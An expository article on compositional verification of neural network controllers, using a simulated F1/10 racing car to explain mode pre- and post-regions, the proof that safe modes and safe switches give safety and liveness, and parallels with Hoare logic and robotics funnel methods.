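# Compositional verification of neural network controllers by splitting a task into modes with preconditions and postconditions

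## The problem and the concepts needed to follow it

Compositional verification of neural network controllers is a way to prove that a machine steered by a neural network stays safe for as long as it runs. An engineer splits the machine's task into a few kinds of sub-task, proves a limited statement about each kind, and then proves that each sub-task ends in a state from which any sub-task that may follow can start. The idea comes from program verification, the field that proves software correct. Splitting the task helps because the tools that analyse a network together with a moving machine lose precision the longer the motion they analyse, so a direct proof about a long drive usually fails.

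In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) developed the method using a simulated F1/10 car, a small vehicle from an autonomous racing competition.

### The car, the track and the loop

The car drives between walls on a track 1.5 metres wide. The track consists of five kinds of segment: a straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and sharper 120-degree left and right turns. Turns have a fixed length, while a straight can have any length above a minimum. Segments join end to end in any order. Even if all straights had the same length, ten segments could be arranged in 5¹⁰ ways, nearly ten million.

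The car's *state* at any instant consists of four numbers: two for its position, one for its heading θ and one for its speed v. In a standard bicycle model, the position changes at the rates v·cos θ and v·sin θ, and the heading at the rate (v/ℓ)·tan φ, where ℓ is the car's length (0.45 metres) and φ is the angle of the front wheels. The throttle is constant, with a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, so the controller sets only φ, which it updates ten times a second.

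The controller receives an *observation* rather than the state itself. Here, the observation is a list of distances to the nearest wall along the laser rays of a LiDAR scanner, up to 5 metres. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but Ivanov and colleagues used 21 because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of rays. An observation can leave the state ambiguous because, while the corner is still out of range, a scan taken in a sharp turn can look just like one taken in a straight section.

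A neural network controller is a function from observations to actions. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a fixed function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to each result. Training sets the weights, here by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation with a numerical reward), and they stay fixed afterwards. The trained controller is therefore an explicit formula, but it has thousands of constants, and a reader could not pick out any part of it as the rule "steer away from the nearer wall".

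The steering angle changes the car's heading, the heading changes its position, and the position changes the measured distances, which the controller uses to choose the next steering angle. This cycle between controller and car is called the *closed loop*.

### Why a check of the network alone falls short

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), which presented the software later used to verify the car, distinguishes two kinds of statement to prove. The first concerns the network h alone: whenever an observation y meets a given condition, the output u = h(y) meets another condition. For the car, this might be "whenever the rays on the right are short, the wheels point left". The second concerns the closed loop: from every initial state in a given set, the state x(t) has the desired property at all times t ≥ 0.

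Proving how the network responds to its inputs doesn't prove that the closed loop of network and car is safe. A car that always steers away from a nearby wall can still hit it if it starts turning too late, or it can swing across the track into the opposite wall. The network's inputs and outputs don't show how quickly the car responds.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype of it used 45 small neural networks in place of a very large lookup table. Many researchers proved properties of these networks, for instance that the output is a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the flight dynamics and worked backwards from collisions to the states that could precede them. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory,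 and an intruder that only flies straight, they found encounters that end in a collision. They could prove safety only under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, and only for a version of the system that rounds the state before it runs the network.

### Reachable sets, and how the error grows

The *reachable set* at step k contains every state the closed loop can be in after k steps, from any start in a given set and whatever the surroundings do. A simulation follows only one starting state at a time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) defines a system as safe up to step k if none of the reachable sets from step 0 to step k touches the forbidden region.

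No general algorithm can decide which states are reachable in systems that mix continuous motion with jumps. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same car, gives this as the reason tools approximate. They usually compute an *overapproximation*, a set that certainly contains every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If this set doesn't touch the walls, the car can't hit them. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach the states where the set touches a wall.

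A toy version of the car shows how fast the slack builds up. The state is a single number x, the car's offset in metres from the centre line, which starts somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2. At each step, the network computes the correction u = −0.5x and the next offset is x + u, so the offset halves.

A simple interval tool first bounds the network's output u between −0.1 and 0.1. It then adds this interval to the offset's interval, which puts the next offset between −0.3 and 0.3. The upper end, 0.3, is the sum of an offset of 0.2 and a correction of +0.1. That pair never occurs, because the correction at an offset of 0.2 is −0.1, but the tool keeps only the two ranges and doesn't record which correction goes with which offset. In the second step, the range of u is −0.15 to 0.15, and the computed range of offsets widens again.

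| Step | True reachable set | Computed set | Computed width ÷ true width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.30 to 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.45 to 0.45 | 9 |

A third step would give ±0.675 metres. In the 2021 model, the centre of the car must stay at least 0.15 metres from the walls, which leaves 0.60 metres on either side of the centre line. So after three steps (0.3 seconds), the tool can no longer rule out a crash, even though the car is settling into the middle of the track.

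Cai and colleagues call this loss within a single control period the one-step error. They distinguish it from a multi-step error, which arises when a tool replaces the computed shape with a simpler one, such as a group of grid cells, before continuing. In their illustration, all nine cells of a small grid count as reachable after two steps, although the true set would fill fewer than three of them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) also reports that tools that bound single elements accurately give coarse results when an analyst chains them around a loop.

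If the tool treats the network and the motion as one function, the toy car's step becomes x − 0.5x = 0.5x and the error disappears. Cai and colleagues did this for realistic systems and also merged several steps into one large network. On an aircraft-taxiing problem, the older method's final set was 175% larger than theirs. But each merged step adds another copy of the controller and the dynamics, and the combined network soon becomes too complex for the best tools.

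### Modes, safety and liveness

The car's task depends on the segment it is in. A *hybrid automaton* models this with finitely many modes, differential equations for the motion within each mode, and jumps between modes. Each of the five kinds of segment is a mode, and a jump happens when the car reaches the end of a segment. The car doesn't move during a jump, but its coordinates are now measured from the corner of the new segment. Ivanov and colleagues included a jump from the end of every segment to the start of every kind of segment and did not specify which one occurs, so a single automaton represents all possible tracks.

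*Safety* means that on every trajectory from a permitted start, the state is in the safe region at every instant. A parked car is safe, so a useful guarantee also needs *liveness*, the requirement that the system keep making progress. For the car, liveness means that mode switches occur infinitely often, as it drives one segment after another without end. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains its basic operators. Safety is written as "always no collision" and liveness as "always eventually a switch", where "eventually" sets no deadline.

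### Two older strategies

The more direct way to prove closed-loop safety is to fix a horizon and compute reachable sets until the horizon ends. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this as unrolling the control loop. It works for short stretches, and the 2019 study of the car covered seven seconds of driving through one right turn. Over longer stretches error accumulates, and keeping it small takes very precise, computationally demanding analysis. The LiDAR adds to the difficulty because once the computed set is wide enough that a ray might hit either of two walls, the tool has to follow both cases, and the cases multiply. A finished proof also covers only one known track up to a fixed time. The limits were much the same in 2026, when Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues wrote in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in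 the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that such tools usually give guarantees only for bounded horizons and that their performance drops rapidly as systems or horizons grow.

The other strategy avoids the horizon by using an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains every permitted start, contains no forbidden state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. If such a set exists, the system is safe forever by induction, so the verifier only has to examine a single step. For the toy car, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is an inductive invariant, since halving an offset cannot take it out of that range. The interval tool above would fail to confirm this, because it computes a range of −0.3 to 0.3 after one step. An invariant keeps errors from accumulating over many steps, but the analysis of the single step must still be precise.

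Finding the set is harder. For the real car on a straight, the obvious candidate, a box covering a range of offsets and a range of headings, is not invariant. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a car at the right-hand edge of the box, pointing very slightly to the right, leaves the box as soon as it moves, even though the controller soon steers it back. A true invariant depends on how the particular network behaves, and nobody has a readable description of that behavior. Control theorists often look instead for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once checked, imply safety or arrival at a goal. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions are the classical kinds. This search can also become intractable when there are many state variables and the network has many parameters.

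Insight into the physics sometimes makes the problem easy. Daggitt and colleagues treat a car on a straight road in a crosswind, where the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. They prove by induction that the car never leaves the road if the network has one property: whenever the current and previous readings both lie within ±3.25, its output differs by less than 1.25 from the previous reading minus twice the current one. A network verifier can check that property without modelling the physics. A statement about inputs and outputs can therefore suffice, provided someone has derived the right one. Ivanov and colleagues had argued in 2021 that deriving it is, in general, essentially the same problem as finding an invariant. The crosswind controller has only two inputs and a straight road, and it is far from clear what the property would be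 for a controller that reads 21 laser rays and has to deal with corners.

### The modes idea

The third strategy uses the *Hoare triple*, a notation from program verification that Hoare introduced in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. The modern form is {P} c {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the program c runs, the postcondition Q holds when c finishes. This applies only if c finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple.

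Ivanov, Jothimurugan and their co-authors applied this form of statement to neural controllers in 2021. For each mode, P becomes a pre-region, the set of states from which the car may start the segment, and Q becomes a post-region, the set in which it must end; c is the controller that drives the car in between. The *mode condition* is that from every state in the pre-region, the car safely reaches the post-region, with no switch before it arrives. Unlike Hoare's triple, this condition requires that the car does arrive. The *switching condition* is that every switch out of a post-region lands in the pre-region of the next mode. If both conditions hold for all modes, the car is safe and live on any sequence of segments. This strategy combines the older ones, using reachable sets over a short horizon within a segment and an invariant from one segment to the next, where the error starts afresh.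 The car has to work out from its scans which segment it is in, so another learned component, the *mode predictor*, selects the controller. The mode condition has to hold even when the predictor is wrong.

### What a safety claim rests on

A claim that such a car is safe draws on several kinds of evidence. A deductive proof shows that the two conditions imply safety and liveness for any hybrid automaton that meets the assumptions. Computed reachable sets establish the mode condition for one network and one set of equations, as long as the software that computes them is sound. Simulation checks single runs. Hoare described the weakness of this kind of testing when he wrote that programmers try a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work. A deliberate search for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, is good at finding bugs, but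 a search that finds none does not prove that there are none. Statistics can turn many sampled runs into a bound that holds with a stated probability, for conditions like those of the sample. Only physical measurement involves the machine itself. When Ivanov and colleagues put their verified controllers on a real car in 2019, some runs ended in a crash because laser rays glanced off reflective surfaces and gave distance readings that the model did not include.

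## The proof that safe modes and safe switches make every sequence safe

If the car is safe within every segment and every segment ends where the next one can begin, the whole drive should be safe. The proof is short, but it depends on details this summary omits, such as what happens if the car leaves a segment early or stops halfway. Ivanov and colleagues proved the result for hybrid automata in general, and the racing car is one instance.

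### The system in symbols

A state z is a pair (q, x), where q is a mode from a finite set and x is a list of real numbers. For the car, q is the kind of segment and x holds the position, heading and speed. Within a mode, q stays the same and x follows a differential equation x′ = f(z, u), where u is the controller's action.

The system can jump from state z to state z′ if the pair z → z′ is in a set T. Let Exit be the set of states from which at least one jump starts. Jumps are *urgent*, meaning that the system jumps at the first instant its state is in Exit. For such an instant to exist, Exit has to be closed, which means that it includes its boundary. Suppose the exit of a segment consisted only of the positions strictly beyond a finish line. A car on the line would not yet be in Exit, and a car at any point past the line would already have been in Exit a moment before, so there would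 be no first instant in Exit. A state in Exit may have several jumps in T, and any of them may happen.

The controller observes o = h(z). The mode predictor μ uses o to guess the mode, and the network for the guessed mode μ(o) chooses the action, even if the guess is wrong.

With the controller fixed, each state z determines the motion from it until the next jump. The function φ(z, t) gives the state that the system reaches from z after time t if it follows the differential equation and ignores all jumps. A *trajectory* is an infinite sequence of steps z₀ → z₁ → z₂ → … with durations t₀, t₁, t₂, …. Each step is either a stretch of motion, which takes positive time and doesn't touch Exit before its end, or a jump, which takes no time.

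Let Start be the set of permitted initial states and Safe the set of states that are not forbidden. Safety means that every trajectory from Start stays in Safe, both during and between steps. Liveness means that every such trajectory contains infinitely many jumps.

### The four conditions

Each mode q has a pre-region Pre(q) and a post-region Post(q). The theorem needs four facts about them.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
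|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Every initial state lies in a pre-region | Start ⊆ the union of all Pre(q) |
| Exit condition | Every state in a post-region triggers a jump | Post(q) ⊆ Exit, for every q |
| Mode condition | From every state in the pre-region, the system arrives in the post-region, is safe on the way and does not jump before it arrives | For every z in Pre(q) there is a t > 0 such that φ(z, t) ∈ Post(q), φ(z, τ) ∈ Safe for 0 ≤ τ ≤ t, and φ(z, τ) ∉ Exit for 0 ≤ τ < t |
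| Switching condition | Every jump out of a post-region lands in a pre-region | For every z in Post(q) and every z → z′ in T, z′ ∈ Pre(q′) for some q′ |

The start and exit conditions are easy to meet by choosing pre-regions large enough to include Start and post-regions that lie inside Exit. Ivanov and colleagues built both conditions into their procedure for generating regions. The other two conditions need a proof for the particular controller and track, which for the mode condition means computing reachable sets.

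The mode condition for a single mode covers the whole controller. To prove it for the sharp right turn, a verifier has to follow the predictor's output at every moment and apply whichever network that output selects, even when it is the wrong one. The theorem therefore needs no separate assumption about the predictor's accuracy.

The switching condition must hold for every jump. Each landing state z′ comes with its own mode and has to lie in that mode's pre-region. If a segment can lead into a left turn or a right turn, the landing states for both turns have to meet this requirement, because the track, not the controller, determines which turn occurs.

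Roboticists used this kind of condition well before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016), a funnel is a short manoeuvre together with a region guaranteed to contain the robot throughout. One funnel can follow another if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second. The idea goes back to Burridge and co-authors, who applied it in 1999 to controllers that run without a time limit.

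### Why the conditions are enough

The theorem states that if all four conditions hold, the controller is safe and live. It assumes that the step durations in every trajectory sum to infinity, so time advances without bound. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) gives the same proof as the 2021 paper. The proof establishes liveness first because the argument for safety uses it.

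To prove liveness, suppose that some trajectory contains only finitely many jumps out of post-regions. If there is at least one such jump, let z be the state just after the last one, which lies in some Pre(q) by the switching condition. If there are none, let z be the initial state, which lies in some Pre(q) by the start condition.

By the mode condition, the motion from z reaches Post(q) at some time t and doesn't touch Exit before then. The trajectory's durations add up to infinity, so it runs past time t. It can't jump before t because jumps start only in Exit, so it follows the motion into Post(q).

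A trajectory can cut smooth motion into steps of any length, but some step must end exactly at the arrival, so the sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … can't skip over it. This is because the arrival state is in Exit by the exit condition, and a stretch of motion may not touch Exit before its end. Since jumps are urgent, the next step is a jump. It leaves a post-region after the supposedly last jump to do so, which is a contradiction, so there are infinitely many jumps out of post-regions.

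To prove safety, we consider the jumps out of post-regions. Liveness guarantees that each jump is followed by another, so the jumps divide the whole trajectory into finite stretches. The first stretch begins in a pre-region by the start condition, and each later stretch does so by the switching condition. By the mode condition, the system then stays in Safe until it reaches the post-region.

The system cannot jump from an unchecked state before it reaches the post-region, because the mode condition rules out contact with Exit until then. The first jump in the stretch is therefore the one out of the post-region, and it ends the stretch. The jump takes no time, and the states on both sides of it are safe. Since every instant belongs to one of these stretches, the system is safe throughout.

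The proof is an induction over segments, much like Hoare's rule for running one program after another. The only fact it uses about the car's history is that the car enters each segment in a pre-region, so the number of earlier segments doesn't matter.

### An invented example with two modes

In this invented example, a car drives along a corridor made of segments, each of which takes one second to cross. Only the car's lateral offset x from the centre line matters, and the car is safe as long as |x| ≤ 0.3.

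Each segment uses one of two modes, and x is the car's offset at the start of the segment. Mode A halves the offset and adds a small disturbance w, so the offset at the end is 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05. Mode B pushes the car outward, so the offset at the end is 1.2x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.02. Within a segment, the offset changes in only one direction, so it is largest at one of the two ends. At the end of a segment, the car jumps to the start of the next one with its offset unchanged. The formal setting has no randomness within a mode, so the value of w for the next segment is chosen during the jump.

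We choose |x| ≤ 0.20 as the pre-region of A and |x| ≤ 0.15 as the pre-region of B. In the worst case, A ends at 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B ends at 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.20, so the post-regions are |x| ≤ 0.15 for A and |x| ≤ 0.20 for B. The car stays well within 0.3 in both modes, so the mode condition holds. The remaining step is to compare each post-region with the pre-region of the mode that follows.

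| Jump | Largest offset at the end of the segment | Largest offset allowed at the next start | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.15 | 0.20 | yes |
| A to B | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes |
| B to A | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| B to B | 0.20 | 0.15 | no |

The theorem applies if the track never has two B segments in a row. The car can then safely alternate between A and B forever, even though B on its own drives it towards the wall.

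The failed check here reflects a real danger. Starting at 0.15 with the worst disturbance each time, a run of B segments takes the offset to 0.20, then 0.26, then 0.332, and the car hits the wall in the third segment. A check can also fail when the system is safe, if the regions are poorly chosen.

Testing short tracks could easily miss this kind of failure. The sequence A, B, B is safe from any start in A's pre-region, with worst offsets of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.26. If the track repeats the sequence, the next three offsets are 0.18, 0.236 and 0.3032, and the car crashes in the sixth segment. With two A segments in each round instead of one, the repeated sequence A, A, B, B is safe forever. The pre-regions above can't prove that, because B still follows B. But an engineer can treat the four places in the round as separate modes, with pre-regions of 0.24, 0.17, 0.135 and 0.182. The last B then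 ends at no more than 0.2384, inside the 0.24 where the round begins, and all the conditions hold. Whether the proof succeeds can therefore depend on how finely the engineer divides the track into modes.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

The same corridor shows that each condition is needed. In each case below, the other conditions still hold.

Without the *start condition*, the car could begin in a B segment at an offset of 0.25. That offset is safe, but it lies outside B's pre-region, so no proof covers it. By the end of the segment, the offset may be 1.2 × 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.32.

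The *exit condition* is easy to overlook. Suppose the post-region of A is halfway along the segment, where no jumps start. The car reaches it safely, so the mode condition holds. The switching condition also holds, but only because there are no jumps to check. The car still has to drive the second half of the segment, where it may turn into the wall or stop.

The *mode condition* has three parts:

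- Without arrival, a car that brakes to a halt after 0.4 seconds would pass. It is safe, but it never completes the segment, so liveness fails.
- Without safety on the way, a car could swing out to 0.35 in the middle of a segment and be back at 0.10 by the end. Both ends look fine, and the car has hit the wall. (This example gives up the rule that the offset changes in one direction only.)
- Without the ban on early jumps, a side exit could spoil the proof. Say that halfway along an A segment there is an opening, which the car takes whenever its offset there is above 0.10, and which puts it into a B segment at an offset of 0.25. A calculation that ignores the opening would show the car arriving in A's post-region. The real car takes the side exit and may hit the wall, and the switching condition doesn't help, because the opening is not part of any post-region.

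All modes must also use the same definition of safety along the way. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives an example of what happens otherwise. A point moves along a line at a speed between −1 and 1. One controller has a certificate for staying at or above 0, another for staying at or below 1, and the point starts at 0.5, where both requirements hold. The first controller moves the point right at full speed for two units of time, to 2.5. This satisfies the first requirement, but any combined plan that contains this stretch violates the second. The theorem avoids the problem by using a single set Safe for all modes.

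The run of B segments above shows why the *switching condition* is needed. Every B segment that starts within 0.15 is safe, but the second segment in the run may start at 0.20.

### Infinitely many switches in a finite time

The assumption that the durations add up to infinity rules out *Zeno* behaviour, in which a trajectory makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. The standard example, which *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) also discusses, is an idealised bouncing ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce. If the first flight takes one second and each later flight lasts half as long as the one before, the flights take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 seconds. The ball bounces infinitely often in those two seconds, so the sequence of steps never reaches any later time.

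The theorem would be of little use if it allowed such a trajectory, because it would guarantee safety for only a finite time. If a corridor's segments took 1 second, then ½, then ¼, and so on, the car could satisfy all four conditions and jump infinitely often, so it would count as live. But "safe at every step" would cover only the first two seconds. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), a tutorial, describes runs of this kind as physically unrealizable, but the model allows them, so a proof about the model has to exclude them. The assumption also excludes trajectories, permitted by the notation, that divide one second of ordinary driving into infinitely many ever-shorter steps and so never reach the end of a two-second segment.

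The assumption holds for the racing car because, as Ivanov and colleagues explain, the car has to drive through a whole segment before it can jump again, and its speed has an upper limit. At 2.4 metres per second, a 4.8-metre path takes at least two seconds.

In many other systems, the assumption follows from the conditions themselves. The mode condition forbids contact with Exit from time zero onwards, so no state in a pre-region is in Exit. If the pre-regions are closed and bounded, as boxes are, each lies at some positive distance from Exit. If the state's rate of change also has an upper limit, covering that distance takes a minimum time, and with finitely many modes, one minimum works for all of them. *Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems* (2022) gives a similar test: the sets where jumps start and land must not touch, even at their boundaries, and the jump times must not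 accumulate.

Designers have to be more careful when a system can switch back and forth at the same threshold. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) warns that a control system would fail if it got caught in Zeno switching, which means switching modes infinitely often in a finite time. As a remedy, it describes using separate thresholds for switching one way and switching back. A quantity that changes continuously can't cross the gap between them infinitely often in a finite time.

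### Why the order of the segments doesn't matter

The racing car's automaton lets any kind of segment follow any other, so each track corresponds to one sequence of jumps. The theorem covers all trajectories of the automaton, and its proof uses only the state after each jump, regardless of which jump occurred. The guarantee therefore holds whether the track is drawn in advance, assembled at random, or extended by an opponent watching the car drive.

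With five modes, the verifier must prove the mode condition 5 times and the switching condition for 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs, which makes 30 checks. The same 30 checks cover all 9,765,625 tracks of ten segments and the roughly 95 trillion tracks of twenty. These counts treat straights of different lengths as one kind. In general, m modes need at most m + m² checks. If some segments can never follow others, the engineer can leave those jumps out of T and skip their checks, as with B after B.

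The 5 mode checks are much harder than the 25 pair checks because they need reachable sets for the car and its networks. The pair checks involve only the change of coordinates at a jump. Ivanov and colleagues note that this change is affine, meaning that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant. An affine map turns a box, or any other shape with flat sides and no dents, into another such shape. Checking the corners of the result is therefore enough to show that it fits inside the next pre-region. A box in four dimensions has 16 corners, so the 25 pairs need at most 400 corner checks, each against a few linear inequalities.

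Covering every order requires each pre-region to contain the post-regions of all five modes. The larger a pre-region is, the more starting states the mode check has to handle. A larger pre-region also usually leads to a larger post-region, which then has to fit inside all the pre-regions. In the invented corridor, the regions can be made to fit if B follows only A, but not if B may follow itself.

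Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, extend the idea to systems that fail with some probability. They look for one condition that serves as both precondition and postcondition for every kind of sub-task. If each sub-task preserves that condition and fails with probability at most ε, then a sequence of k sub-tasks, in any order, fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound grows with k. With ε = 0.01, it is 63% for a hundred sub-tasks. The 2021 theorem avoids this growth because it allows no failures within a mode.

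### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem is about the hybrid automaton, so it applies to a machine only as far as the automaton describes that machine. Suppose the true disturbance in mode B of the invented corridor is 0.10 instead of 0.02. The proof above remains correct for the model, but a real car that starts at 0.20 and alternates between A and B can reach offsets of 0.15, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.328, and hits the wall in its fourth segment. The set Safe is also part of the model. For the racing car, it contains every position far enough from the walls, so the theorem does not cover collisions between cars.

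Even in simulation, the racing car does not quite match the formal setting, in which the controller depends only on the current observation and reacts continuously. The car's mode predictor keeps its previous prediction until a separate network detects that the car has left the segment. The controller also runs only ten times a second, so it can detect a new segment up to a tenth of a second late, by which time the car has travelled up to 0.24 metres. Ivanov and colleagues dealt with the delay by extending the pre-region by 0.25 metres along the track, and their verification tool tracks the predictor's memory as additional modes. For the theorem to apply exactly to this car, the state must include the remembered prediction, and the switching condition must cover every prediction the car might bring from the previous segment.

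The theorem also doesn't guarantee that suitable regions exist. None exist if the segments in the corridor can come in any order, because even a car that starts exactly on the centre line can reach an offset of 0.1 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) after n B segments in a row, which is 0.258 after seven and 0.330 after eight. The only remedies are a better controller for B or a restriction on the track.

When regions do exist, some choices tolerate larger disturbances than others. The pre-regions of 0.20 and 0.15 leave no margin, because A can end at exactly the largest offset that B allows. If the disturbance in A were 0.06, A could end at 0.16 and the proof would fail. With pre-regions of 0.28 for A and 0.21 for B, the post-regions under the original disturbances are 0.19 and 0.272, and the proof still holds if the disturbance in A rises to 0.06. These numbers are quick to find because the corridor has only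 one state variable and two formulas. For a car with four state variables and a neural network controller, Ivanov and colleagues had to search for the regions using simulated drives.

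## Comparison with Hoare logic and with other ways of dividing a proof

A Hoare triple is a statement about one piece of a program. To prove something about a long program, a verifier proves a triple for each piece and combines the triples using a small set of rules. Each rule has a counterpart in the proof about the car, but the analogy has limits, and these explain much of why a neural controller is harder to verify than ordinary software.

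### Hoare's rules and their counterparts

In the table, "c; d" means running c and then d, "c or d" means running one of the two without specifying which, and "repeat c" means running c any number of times.

| Rule | If the verifier proves | then it follows that | Counterpart for modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | {P} c {Q} and {Q} d {R} | {P} c; d {R} | One segment follows another |
| Consequence | P implies P′, {P′} c {Q′}, and Q′ implies Q | {P} c {Q} | A post-region fits inside the next pre-region |
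| Choice | {P} c {Q} and {P} d {Q} | {P} c or d {Q} | The track decides which segment comes next |
| Loop | {I} c {I} | {I} repeat c {I} | The union of all pre-regions holds after every switch |

For the invented corridor, the two mode conditions are the triples {|x| ≤ 0.20} A {|x| ≤ 0.15} and {|x| ≤ 0.15} B {|x| ≤ 0.20}. A's postcondition is B's precondition, so the sequencing rule gives {|x| ≤ 0.20} A; B {|x| ≤ 0.20}. This triple has the same precondition and postcondition, so by the loop rule |x| ≤ 0.20 still holds after the car drives A and then B any number of times.

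When A follows A, the first A's postcondition, |x| ≤ 0.15, is stricter than the second's precondition, |x| ≤ 0.20. The consequence rule lets us chain the two because the postcondition implies the precondition. Checking that a post-region fits inside a pre-region is the same step, with sets in place of formulas and inclusion in place of implication.

Suppose that every second segment is an A and that each of the others is an A or a B, depending on the track. After an A, the offset is at most 0.15. From there, another A ends with an offset of at most 0.125 and a B with one of at most 0.20, so the choice rule gives {|x| ≤ 0.15} A or B {|x| ≤ 0.20}. The precondition of the choice has to be strong enough for both modes, so its limit of 0.15 comes from B, which has the stricter precondition.

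A whole drive is a loop whose body is "cross the current segment, then switch". Its invariant I is the union of the pre-regions. In the corridor, I is the condition that the car is in an A segment with |x| ≤ 0.20 or in a B segment with |x| ≤ 0.15. It holds at the start and after every switch, but it may fail in between. For example, the offset can be 0.17 halfway through a B segment. The loop body of a program may likewise break the invariant as long as it restores it by the end.

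Hoare's loop rule includes the test that ends the loop. If {I and b} c {I} holds, then so does {I} while b do c {I and not b}. For a drive that never ends, b is always true, so the postcondition is "I and false", which no state satisfies. This postcondition is correct, because there is no final state, but it is useless, and all the information in such a proof is in the invariant.

### Finishing, and finishing in bounded time

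*Total correctness* means that a Hoare triple holds and that the program finishes. To prove that a loop finishes, verifiers usually find a whole number that decreases with every iteration and can't go below zero.

The mode condition corresponds to total correctness, because the car must arrive. The formula requires only that each starting state have some arrival time, but Ivanov and colleagues describe a stronger condition in words, arrival within a bounded number of steps. Suppose a pre-region allowed every speed above zero and the car kept its initial speed v along a 5-metre segment. It would arrive after 5/v seconds from any start, but no single time limit would cover all starts. A tool proves the stronger condition if it computes reachable sets up to a fixed horizon and finds that every state has arrived by then. If T is the longest such horizon among the modes, the car completes any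 n segments within nT.

So each round of the loop is totally correct, while the loop as a whole runs forever on purpose.

### Where the likeness fails

A Hoare triple relates the state before a program runs to the state after it, and places no condition on the states in between. This suits a program that moves money between two accounts, where the total may be wrong for a moment between the two assignments without doing harm. But a car that touches the wall even for a moment has crashed, so the mode condition must require safety at every instant. In an ordinary program, a verifier could get the same effect by adding a variable that records any violation and requiring in the postcondition that there was none, but continuous motion has no separate steps at which to update such a variable.

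Hoare's rules also require program text. His assignment axiom gives the condition that must hold before x := x + 1 by replacing x with x + 1 in the condition wanted afterwards. For x ≤ 5 to hold afterwards, x + 1 ≤ 5 must hold before. Larger proofs are built from steps like this, each of which depends on how a line of code is written. A mode contains a differential equation, which is not a sequence of assignments, and a network. The axiom would apply to the network if it were written out as multiplications, additions and hyperbolic tangents, but the resulting formula would have thousands of constants and nobody could simplify it by hand. The verifier therefore has to establish the triple for a mode by computation, and the rules apply only at the switches.

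The remaining difference mainly affects maintenance. In a program, an engineer can replace a procedure with another that satisfies the same triple, and all proofs that use the procedure stay valid. This doesn't hold for the car's modes, because each mode condition covers the full controller, as Ivanov and colleagues remark. When the predictor is wrong, the network for straights may steer the first part of a sharp turn, so retraining that network invalidates the old proof for sharp turns. Retraining the predictor invalidates the proofs of all five modes.

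The 25 switching checks compare only regions, so they remain valid after a network is retrained as long as the regions do. A mode's proof also remains valid if its reachable sets show that the retrained network never runs in that mode. A mode condition can depend on more than one network because the car has a limited view of the track. Ivanov and colleagues also tested a variant in which the controller receives the true state and the predictor always reports the true mode. If each mode had a separate network in that variant, each mode condition would depend on only one network, and the proof would again be modular, as it is with Hoare's rules.

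### Controllers chained by their regions of attraction

The older robotics methods for chaining controllers rest on the *region of attraction*, the set of all states from which a controller steers the system to a resting state. Suppose a system has a single variable that, under its controller, follows x′ = −x + x³, with a resting state at 0. From any start between −1 and 1, the term −x outweighs x³ and x moves towards 0. From any start above 1, x³ outweighs −x and x grows without limit. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval from −1 to 1. To start from x = 3, an engineer needs another controller that first brings x into this interval. A controller that settles at 1.2 does not help, because 1.2 is still outside the interval, even though it is much closer to 0 than 3 is.

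In the method Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek published in 1999, one controller *prepares* another if its goal lies inside the other's region of attraction. They began with the controller for the final goal and worked backwards, each time adding a controller that prepares one already in the collection, until the regions covered the states they cared about. At any moment, the robot runs the controller closest to the final goal among those whose region contains the current state. They demonstrated the method on a robot arm that used a paddle to bat a ball past an obstacle.

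In 2010, Tedrake and co-authors automated the backward construction with *LQR-trees*. LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is a standard method for designing a controller that holds a system close to a given state or path. The LQR-trees algorithm picks a starting state at random, plans a path from it to the existing tree, fits an LQR controller to the path and computes a funnel around it. The funnel at time t is the set of states with V(x, t) ≤ ρ(t), where V measures how far the system is from the path and ρ sets the funnel's width. The system can't leave the funnel if V grows more slowly than ρ wherever the two are equal. When V and the dynamics are polynomials, software can prove this condition by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which are never negative.

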